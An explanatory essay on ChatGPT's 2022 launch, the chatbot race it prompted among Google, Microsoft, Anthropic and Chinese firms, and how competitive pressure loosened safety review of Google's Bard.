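# ChatGPT's launch, the race that followed, and the case for reviewing AI launches for their wider effects

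## What OpenAI launched in November 2022, and why then

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, released it to the public for free on 30 November 2022. The company called it a "research preview", presenting it as an early test rather than a finished product. Over the following months, Google, Microsoft and other companies rushed to release their own chatbots, and people commonly date the current commercial race in AI to ChatGPT's launch.

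Safety checks before an AI release mostly concern the product, such as whether it gives dangerous advice or whether criminals could use it. ChatGPT was fairly harmless compared with what came later, yet its release changed how other companies behaved. One question for AI governance, the field concerned with the rules and institutions under which companies build and release AI, is whether anyone should have had to approve the launch with those wider effects in mind. An answer has to start with what OpenAI released and why its leaders chose that moment.

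### A chat window on an existing model

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of human writing. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, loosely inspired by the connections in a brain. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described the trained model as a map of how likely words are to appear next to one another in a given context. Given the beginning of a text, the model can continue it plausibly, a word or part of a word at a time. This lets it do many kinds of work, from translation to writing computer code.

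OpenAI already had a powerful model of this sort, GPT-3, which came out in 2020, but it was hard to steer. A model that continues text may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI addressed this with further training on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI (2022) described the steps in its launch post. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned from these. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, a reward model, which scores replies, and adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. It repeated this process several times.

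OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method it had used for InstructGPT, a model that followed written instructions, and described the differences as slight. ChatGPT was a tuned version of a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. VentureBeat's launch-day article, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, introduced the chatbot as one more member of that series, after a passage on a new text model, davinci-003. Software developers could already reach OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, but the general public did not have a free page built for conversation.

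ChatGPT did improve on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI published both models' replies to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to pretend that he had come in 2015. Its ability to catch false premises and take follow-up questions made it more useful, but the gain was more in how it handled requests than in how powerful it was. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that some people at bigger firms found the hype annoying because the underlying technology was not all that new. Picciano (2023) reprinted his column in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

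They were right about the technology, but people easily underrate a window that anyone can type into. Kahn compared ChatGPT's launch to the arrival in 1994 of Netscape Navigator, which was how most people discovered the internet, even though web browsers had existed since 1990. Within 24 hours of ChatGPT's release, an engineer had asked it to debug his code, a food blogger had asked it for a cookie recipe, and a dermatologist had asked it medical questions. Many students gave it their homework.

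OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, that it would sometimes comply with harmful instructions, and that its filter for unsafe content would miss some of it. Users could report problems and enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called ChatGPT "an early demo" in a Twitter thread that the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) revisited three years later. Employees called it a "low-key research preview" and put the phrase on laptop stickers. The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Willison (2023). No one had told the company's board about the launch either.

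### Thirty million users or a hundred million

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days, a mark that Facebook took ten months to reach, as Kahn noted. That figure is undisputed, but later ones conflict. Two people who knew the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its debut, and about five million visits a day. Most people repeat a figure of 100 million users for the same period. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, traced that figure to Similarweb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions, and thought the 30 million much more reliable.

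Simple division also supports the figure of 30 million. Five million visits a day make about 150 million a month, which is five visits each for 30 million users but only one and a half each for 100 million. The lower rate is possible for a novelty that many people tried once, and the two user figures may count different things, since "users" can mean everyone who ever signed up or everyone who visited in a given month. But people who had seen the company's own numbers were better placed to know than an outside firm working from a sample of browsers, so 30 million is the better figure for early February 2023.

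On 6 November 2023, Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). The Information (2026) reported, from data that OpenAI had shared internally, that the weekly figure was close to one billion by July 2026.

Even the lower early figure was unusually high. Instagram needed nearly a year to reach its first 10 million users, and OpenAI's staff had expected far less of ChatGPT. The higher figure had a shaky basis, but it may still have influenced competitors and investors, because they act on the numbers they read.

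### Two weeks in November

For most of 2022 OpenAI was working towards the release of its next model, GPT-4, which was much stronger than GPT-3.5 and nearly ready. Three people with knowledge of the company told Roose that the plan was to release it in early 2023, with a few chatbots that let people try it. In June 2026 Reuters reported, in a story that Inside Retail carried, that some employees had been building a "super-assistant" while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Four people familiar with the matter said that officials at one point considered launching the chat-based assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

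In mid-November that plan changed. According to the four people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic, a smaller company founded by former OpenAI employees, was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". In Roose's account of the same moment, an executive told employees that the company would release a free chatbot named "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks, which confused people who had spent the year on GPT-4. OpenAI released it thirteen days later.

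All of these sources are anonymous, and some of the same people may have spoken to both reporters. Roose wrote within three months of the launch, when memories were fresh, and reported only that some executives feared "rival companies" might upstage them. Reuters named Anthropic. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were openly hostile and racing each other to the stock market, which gave people close to either firm some reason to remember the launch as a contest between the two. The reports agree on the month, the deadline, the plan that OpenAI dropped and the fear of a competitor, so those details are solid. The competitor was probably Anthropic, but that is less certain because it comes from accounts given years later.

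People at OpenAI have also given reasons unrelated to rivals. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about, and that OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data. Releasing the general chatbot was close to a last resort. Forbes gave a similar account, quoted by Willison, and added that excitement over image generators such as Stable Diffusion helped change minds in November. Nick Turley of OpenAI has stressed the need for feedback from users. According to the interview summary *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, the API was a poor way to learn from them, because changes to a model broke customers' apps and complaints arrived second-hand. The team released the chatbot just before the holidays and expected to wind it down once they had learned enough. OpenAI also had money to consider,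 since it was raising a large round of investment, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

These explanations are more compatible than they first seem. The failed expert chatbots and the wish for feedback explain why OpenAI had an unreleased chatbot and saw some use in letting people try it. They do not explain the two-week deadline, or why OpenAI would change a plan to launch with a far better model a few months later. A team that only wanted feedback could have collected it in January. Fear of a rival does explain the hurry, and it makes the launch a case of pre-emption, which means releasing a product earlier than one otherwise would so that no rival gets there first. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to March, the rumour moved the launch forward by about three and a half months. However, Reuters's sources said only that OpenAI had "considered" a March launch, not that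 it had scheduled one.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

The rumour had some basis. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. The parting was bitter. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), that Amodei saw Altman's conduct, including a lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft, as a danger to humanity and not just ordinary executive manoeuvring. Hao summed up Amodei's position as speeding up AI development while throttling its adoption. A company run on that principle would build a strong chatbot and hold back its release, as Anthropic did.

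Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of a public release. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic* that the training ended that summer. Either way, Claude existed months before ChatGPT appeared, but Anthropic didn't release it to the public until March 2023.

Anthropic's stated reasons for delaying Claude's release have changed slightly over time. In 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months and gave two reasons for it: the company was not sure of the model's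 safety properties, and it was not sure it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". A year later, in The Singju Post's transcript *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), he mentioned only the race. He said that Anthropic feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely, and that it waited until someone else had released a chatbot before releasing its own. He thought the world had "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

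This account deserves some skepticism, because it is a chief executive describing his own restraint to an interviewer who had just told him that the public distrusts people who claim to do good. But Anthropic published the central fact, that it had Claude and did not release it, on its website in March 2023, long before the story became an anecdote.

Anthropic kept Claude back partly for fear of starting a race, but explained this publicly only after ChatGPT was out. In November, OpenAI seems to have heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but not that it had decided to hold it back. To outsiders, a company with a working product it doesn't intend to launch looks much like one that is about to launch. If Reuters's sources are right, Altman prepared for a launch that Anthropic had chosen not to make, and Anthropic's restraint helped to prompt the race it was meant to avoid. Anthropic then released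 Claude because another company had already launched a chatbot.

None of this shows that holding Claude back was a mistake. Had Anthropic launched in the summer of 2022, the race might simply have started then. The weakness of the delay was that in November 2022 Anthropic was making a sacrifice without signaling it to anyone. It is hard to see an easy fix, since a company can hardly announce that it is withholding a powerful chatbot without revealing that it has one. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the delay was well enough known by October 2023 for Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, to praise it in a paper on costly signals, meaning actions that require enough sacrifice to show that a promise is sincere.

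### The hazard of a model and the effects of a launch

Releasing a chatbot can raise two kinds of concern. *Model hazard* is harm that comes from what a model can do or how it behaves, such as when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash and acts on a fluent but wrong answer. An *ecosystem effect* is a change that a launch causes in the conduct of rivals, investors, institutions or the public, regardless of the model's own hazards. One example is Google's "code red" over ChatGPT, when the company began to fast-track its own AI products. Google wasn't reacting to the chatbot's errors, and a more accurate ChatGPT would, if anything, have alarmed it more.

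The ecosystem effect that most concerns people in AI safety is *acceleration risk*. Hao defined it as the risk of heightening competition between companies or countries and so speeding up AI development to a dangerous degree. In 2023, OpenAI used the term for the danger that one of its own releases might lead to racing and lower safety standards.

The idea behind these terms predates ChatGPT. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published in February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses a system for bad ends. Both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how those incentives in turn shape the technology. Their historical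 example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one well-known reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

They also examined a case that looked like an accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More skilled engineers or less pressure might have helped.

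Model hazard, then, covers both accidents and misuse. Ecosystem effects are structural, but the term is narrower than "structural risk" because it covers only the effects of a single launch. ChatGPT's release shows that the structural relation can run both ways, since competition determined the launch date and the launch then intensified the competition.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in their 2019 essay that in many situations the level of risk would hardly change if a single actor behaved differently, so dealing with one launch at a time may not reduce it much. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. If several companies had similar chatbots nearly ready in late 2022, stopping one of them might have changed little except which company launched first.

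Suppose OpenAI had held a strict *launch review*, a formal decision before release on whether, when and how a product goes out. The reviewers would have considered a model from a series that had finished training months earlier, and a company with years of experience in offering its models to developers. OpenAI could have told them, as it told the public, that its training had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs. They would also have seen a list of known faults and a channel for reporting new ones. On model hazard alone they would very likely have approved the release, which seems reasonable. But none of this evidence would have helped them predict what Google would do in December, or what Anthropic would do once it no longer had a reason to wait. To consider those reactions, they would have needed a review that examined the effects of the launch even when the model itself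 looked low in hazard, as GPT-3.5 did.

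## How Google, Microsoft and others responded

Companies need months to train a large language model, and several had been building them for years, so a chatbot released in early 2023 was not necessarily a response to ChatGPT. Better evidence of a response is that a company moved staff from other work or brought a deadline forward, and that insiders gave ChatGPT as the reason. There is plenty of such evidence for Google. Microsoft's response is harder to identify because it was OpenAI's largest backer and had plans for OpenAI's technology before ChatGPT launched.

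### The chatbot Google already had

Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that ChatGPT and nearly all its rivals use, and the company soon used it in search. In 2021 Google presented LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which was trained specifically for conversation. Its engineers prepared it for the presentation by having it talk as the planet Pluto. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tried this at home with his son. He recalled in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times podcast episode, that Pluto became lonely and the conversation left him sad. In the summer of 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that LaMDA was sentient. He was wrong, but the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz thought LaMDA showed how far chatbots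 had come.

Outsiders could use LaMDA only in a restricted form. In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an experimental app that let a small number of people try a few narrow demonstrations. Pichai explained the restrictions in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said Google did not yet have a version that had gone through the full training on human judgements that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic". He also said that years of measuring search quality had given the company a higher standard for what it would release.

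Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that nobody would click on an ad after getting a perfect answer. Casey Newton, a Hard Fork host, pointed out that a company has good reason to stay quiet when its competitors have released nothing similar. Meanwhile, some of the people who built the technology left. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google later based its public chatbot partly on the work of Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who by then were running their own chatbot start-up.

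Executives now mostly cite concerns about quality, and these were probably real. But they don't fully explain Google's schedule, which changed a great deal after ChatGPT's launch, even though the launch did nothing to make LaMDA less toxic.

### The "code red"

In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT's release. They compared this to pulling the fire alarm. A memo and an audio recording they obtained showed that Pichai had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. The reassignment was to last until the company's conference in May.

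Grant and Metz cited the memo and the recording for Pichai's part in the reorganisation, but they did not say where the phrase "code red" came from or which manager had used it. In January 2023 the newspaper reported, in a follow-up that the Deccan Herald carried, that Pichai himself had declared the code red.

Pichai denied this on Hard Fork at the end of March, laughing at the question and saying that he "did not issue a code red". He accepted that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and said he was asking teams to "move with urgency". His denial contradicts the January report, which named him, but not the December report, which named only "management". For the history of the race, the urgency he confirmed matters more than who used the words "code red".

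On the podcast he was less direct about the cause. He spoke of an exciting point of inflection and didn't say that a competitor had forced him to act. In October 2025 he came closer to saying so. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quoted him as saying that ChatGPT's launch had excited him, contrary to what outsiders felt, because he "knew the window had shifted". That is a happier description than an alarm, but in both accounts ChatGPT changed Google's course.

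Other reports describe how the urgency affected staff. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* summarised a Bloomberg report whose sources said that Google would have to add generative AI, which produces text or images, within months to every major product with more than a billion users. Pichai was working on individual features like a product manager. One employee described the dozens of new projects as "throwing spaghetti at the wall", while others were pleased that they could finally build products. Newton had heard that promotions and bonuses now depended on AI goals. An employee who worked on AI told Sraders (2023), in *Despite a rocky start*, that the company had sped up its projects and was "trying to respond super quickly".

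A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had mainly encouraged more internal testing of its AI products, and that most employees would spend no extra time on AI. The second point may well be true of a company that size, but it is little evidence of how the teams building the chatbot worked. Several newsrooms reported the urgency, their accounts agree, and the chief executive confirmed the main point on the record, so there is little reason to doubt them.

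### The founders and the twenty products

The return of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. They had given up their daily roles in 2019, but in December 2022 they held several meetings with executives about ChatGPT at Pichai's invitation, according to the Deccan Herald. They reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search. Pichai confirmed on Hard Fork that he had called them and had "a few meetings", but added that Brin had been spending time with the engineers for a while.

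Brin's own story supports him. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, reported, Brin had planned to spend his retirement studying physics in cafés, which closed when the pandemic came. He went back to the office when Google began letting small numbers of employees in, and started on the work that would lead to Gemini, Google's later model. By 2023 he was there three or four times a week. ChatGPT explains the strategy meetings of December, then, and perhaps the frequency of his visits, but Brin's return to the office had begun for other reasons. (The same article noted that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own in December 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 fresh on the market.)

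The second sign is a slide presentation, seen by The New York Times, that laid out Google's plans to unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. A panel of senior executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss the company's plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. The speed of that meeting suggests a response to ChatGPT, but the product list is more mixed evidence. It included an image editor, a tool for trying on clothes, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a green-screen feature for YouTube and an app for viewing shoes in 3D. Nobody could have conceived all of this in two weeks, and few of these products had anything to do with a chatbot. The image tools competed with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which already had more than three million users. Google seems to have gathered up many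 existing projects, given them dates and presented them as a programme.

The slides are also the closest thing on record to Google's plans when ChatGPT appeared. For conversation with the public, they listed a third version of AI Test Kitchen, due in May 2023, so Google still expected its next step to be another experimental app.

### Bard

Google announced a chatbot for everyone. The company gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired investigation that drew on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, said that Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers began asking for work at "Bard speed", which staff understood to mean much faster than usual.

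Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) introduced it as an experimental service that ran on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. "Trusted testers" would get it first and the public "in the coming weeks". Pichai presented Bard as the next stage of a long programme of research and did not mention ChatGPT, but Fortune (2023) described the post that day as Google's response to a disruptive threat.

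Google published a short animation to demonstrate Bard, in which a user asked what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, shortly before Google gave a presentation on AI and search in Paris. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% that day, and that the company lost $100 billion in market value.

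Coulter and Bensinger attributed the $100 billion fall to investors' disappointment with the Paris event as well as to the astronomy error in Google's advertisement. Google didn't say how or when it would build Bard into its main search engine, and Microsoft had shown a chatbot working inside Bing the day before. Although people often blame the fall on the error, investors were more likely reacting to the prospect that Google would lose ground in search, which the error made easier to believe. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the same story, blamed the mistake on a rushed announcement after weeks of scrambling to catch up. Google said the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week.

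Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Pichai warned that "things will go wrong", and they soon did. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, reported that the chatbot had called Google a monopoly and asked for the government to break it up. Reviews were lukewarm. On Hard Fork, Pichai compared Bard to a souped-up Honda Civic racing more powerful cars, and said that Google had held back its more capable models until it could be sure of handling them well. Google therefore kept some of its caution even in a hurry, using a small model and waiting six weeks after giving Bard to the first outside testers before opening it to the public.

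Pichai has given two rough estimates of when Google would have launched its chatbot without ChatGPT. In October 2025 he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "a few months down the line". On Cheeky Pint six months later, he said nine months "or something like that". Counting from November 2022, the first estimate gives about March 2023, when Bard in fact opened, and the second gives the end of August. By these estimates, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by somewhere between nothing and five months. He was speaking casually, three years after the event, to audiences who wanted to know why Google had been late. The slides, which included a third AI Test Kitchen, fit the longer estimate better.

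Google's executives also agree that they had misjudged the public. Pichai said in 2023 that people's enthusiasm for ChatGPT had surprised him, and that Google had perhaps focused more on where such models go wrong. Nick Fox, who runs Google's search business, told Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, that he was surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was, and that consumers embraced it anyway. He still thought it would have been wrong for Google to abandon caution and go first. Smith took him to mean that Google, because of its brand, needed a competitor to get people used to less reliable answers first.

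### Microsoft, which had started earlier

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. It also owned GitHub, a code-sharing site that sold a programming assistant running on an OpenAI model. Pichai suggested on Cheeky Pint that this had been a lucky advantage, because the improvement from one model to the next was easier to see in code than in ordinary language, and Google may have missed it.

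In January 2023 Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. ChatGPT's success may have encouraged Microsoft to sign, but it didn't start the negotiations. OpenAI was already raising the money when it launched the chatbot, and as Pichai remembered it, the two companies had made their deal a couple of months before the launch.

Microsoft, too, had almost certainly begun work on an AI version of its search engine, Bing, before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft unveiled a new version of Bing with a chatbot and began admitting users from a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had nearly finished before it released ChatGPT. Microsoft has said that it first saw this model in the summer of 2022. The sixty-nine days after ChatGPT's release were very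 little time to conceive, build and launch a search product on an unreleased model.

ChatGPT probably affected the timing and certainly the publicity. BetaNews' *Google launches its own AI alternative to ChatGPT called Bard* called the Bing launch a "last-minute event" and suggested that Google had timed Bard's announcement to draw attention away from Microsoft. Microsoft could also present its product as related to ChatGPT, which was already widely discussed, and reporters described it as Bing with ChatGPT inside, though it used a newer model.

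Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google the 800-pound gorilla of search. He said that the new Bing would make it come out and dance, and that he wanted people to know who had made it do so. Executives usually describe what a launch will do for customers, but Nadella openly presented the effect on a rival, an example of what the previous section called an ecosystem effect, as one of the launch's purposes.

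Kevin Roose, Newton's co-host, asked Pichai whether he was dancing. Pichai replied that Nadella had probably put it that way so that interviewers would ask, and he found it ironic that a company of Microsoft's size would call anyone else a gorilla. He then said that talk of a race and of being first sometimes concerned him because the technology could cause deep harm. But Google had announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event and shown it again one day after. By February 2023 it was responding to Microsoft as well as to OpenAI, as Microsoft had intended. Some testers soon got hostile and bizarre replies from the new Bing, but by then both companies had publicly committed themselves.

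### The other rivals, in order

The table lists the main releases of the following months, along with the founding of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Date | Days after ChatGPT | Event | What the company already had | A response to ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | 68 | Google announces Bard | LaMDA, since 2021 | Yes |
| 7 February 2023 | 69 | Microsoft unveils the new Bing | Early access to GPT-4 | Planned before; timing probably affected |
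| 24 February 2023 | 86 | Meta releases LLaMA to researchers | Earlier research models | Probably not |
| 9 March 2023 | 99 | Musk incorporates xAI | Nothing | Largely, along with an older quarrel |
| 14 March 2023 | 104 | Anthropic releases Claude | A trained model, since 2022 | Yes, in that it ended a deliberate delay |
| 16 March 2023 | 106 | Baidu unveils Ernie Bot | Ernie language models, since 2019 | Very probably |
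| 21 March 2023 | 111 | Google opens Bard to the public | See above | Yes |
| 11 April 2023 | 132 | Alibaba unveils Tongyi Qianwen | Tongyi models, since 2022 | Very probably |
| 6 May 2023 | 157 | iFlytek launches SparkDesk | Speech and language software | Probably |
| 7 September 2023 | 281 | Tencent unveils Hunyuan | Earlier language models | Unclear |

Anthropic had already built Claude but was holding it back, and ChatGPT's launch removed a reason for waiting. By the time Claude came out, Google had a stake in Anthropic. Sraders reported in February that Google had invested $300 million, reportedly for about 10% of the company, and that Anthropic would use Google as its preferred cloud provider. Google announced Bard the week after making the partnership public, so it was already financing a competitor to its own chatbot. The investor Gaurav Gupta thought Google looked almost like two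 separate businesses, one needing a chatbot and the other needing customers for its data centres.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the clearest example of a company that released a model after ChatGPT but not because of it. LLaMA was a family of language models for researchers, with no chat window for the public. Meta had been publishing models of this kind throughout 2022. One of them, Galactica, went online two weeks before ChatGPT. Scientists complained that it invented facts, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days. LLaMA continued that line of work and would probably have appeared without ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's announcement of a new product group for generative AI, three days after LLaMA's release, is more likely to have been a response.

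Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, confirmed on 7 February that it was preparing Ernie Bot, and Alibaba, the online retailer, said a day later that it was testing a chatbot too. Both statements came in the same three days as Google's and Microsoft's events, so the two companies may have been responding to the Americans' announcements as much as to ChatGPT. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observed numerous Chinese companies "joining the trend". CSET quoted her as attributing some of this to hype that would soon cool. An announcement made to lift the share price is still a reaction to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that anyone built a model sooner.

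Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, made the stronger claim that China's major technology firms rapidly accelerated their work on language models after ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, which gave Chinese firms an opening to offer substitutes, but developers and companies there reached it within weeks through proxy connections and accounts registered abroad. Cai and colleagues made their claim about acceleration only as background, and supported it only with a list of products released between early 2023 and mid-2024.

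The study divided China into cells of about five square kilometres and counted the new companies founded in each. Within each city, it compared cells that had produced at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with cells that had produced none. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, but afterwards the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others, which adds up to 6% of all new firms in the country. This is good evidence that the arrival of chatbots changed what Chinese entrepreneurs did, even though ChatGPT was officially unavailable in China. It can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of Ernie Bot and other local products, and it doesn't explain why Baidu launched in March rather than June.

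Musk's xAI had no model when ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT could not have led it to release an existing one sooner. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and Pichai recalled on Hard Fork that Musk had been deeply worried about AI safety eight years earlier. Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023. About two weeks later, he was among the more than 1,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He announced the company publicly on 12 July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November, almost a year after ChatGPT.

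## How the hurry changed safety review at Google and Microsoft

To tell whether competition made Google and Microsoft less careful, one has to look at their safety reviews rather than their launch dates, because a company in a hurry may check its products faster without lowering its standards. Reporters obtained documents, recordings and interviews that describe who reviewed Google's Bard and Microsoft's new Bing, what the reviewers recommended, and what their managers did next.

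### Google's reviewers before ChatGPT

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. A group called Responsible Innovation, led by Jen Gennai, examined projects across the company for breaches of the principles. Dave (2024), in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, reported that the group sometimes blocked projects, and had stopped the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used for deepfakes.

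The group's authority was limited. Every project had to pass a privacy review, but most teams could choose whether to ask for an AI Principles review. In an undated summary of the process, Google wrote that reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, but that a council of senior executives makes the decision if several products might be affected.

Even so, caution usually prevailed. In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to an April 2023 New York Times investigation, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Digital Trends, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that Google held it back because of the company's standards for "safety and fairness".

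### The Green Lane

The slide presentation that listed Google's planned AI products for 2023 also set out changes to these reviews. A fast track called the "Green Lane" would push the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Teams developing AI would get ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the word obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful. Altman was hardly neutral, but his is the natural interpretation, since Google would not have needed to recalibrate if it wanted to take the same risks as before.

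It is unclear how many products went through the Green Lane. In late January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) still described it as a proposal. The same article reported that Meta employees were sharing memos urging the company to approve AI faster, so at least some of the pressure on reviewers came from ordinary employees.

Much of the hurry at Google came from senior management. After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, the company's chief lawyer, met the senior executives of the Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. Gennai described the meeting to her staff in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. She said that Walker had called AI releases the company's priority and that some executives had replied that they would maintain safety standards.

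Google scores each product's readiness in several categories. At a meeting with her own group in December 2022, Gennai suggested that with the new pace, "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99%, and that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch. Engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported the meeting in a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of new products as long as the company called them "experiments".

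### The Bard evaluation

Shortly before it opened Bard to the public in March 2023, Google asked employees to try it. One called the chatbot a pathological liar. Another found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. A month earlier, an employee had posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

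The formal evaluation matters more than these comments, which are the kind a company asks testers for. Two reviewers from Gennai's group concluded that Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Communications Today cited two people familiar with the process who said that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the evaluation.

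Gennai gave a different account. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

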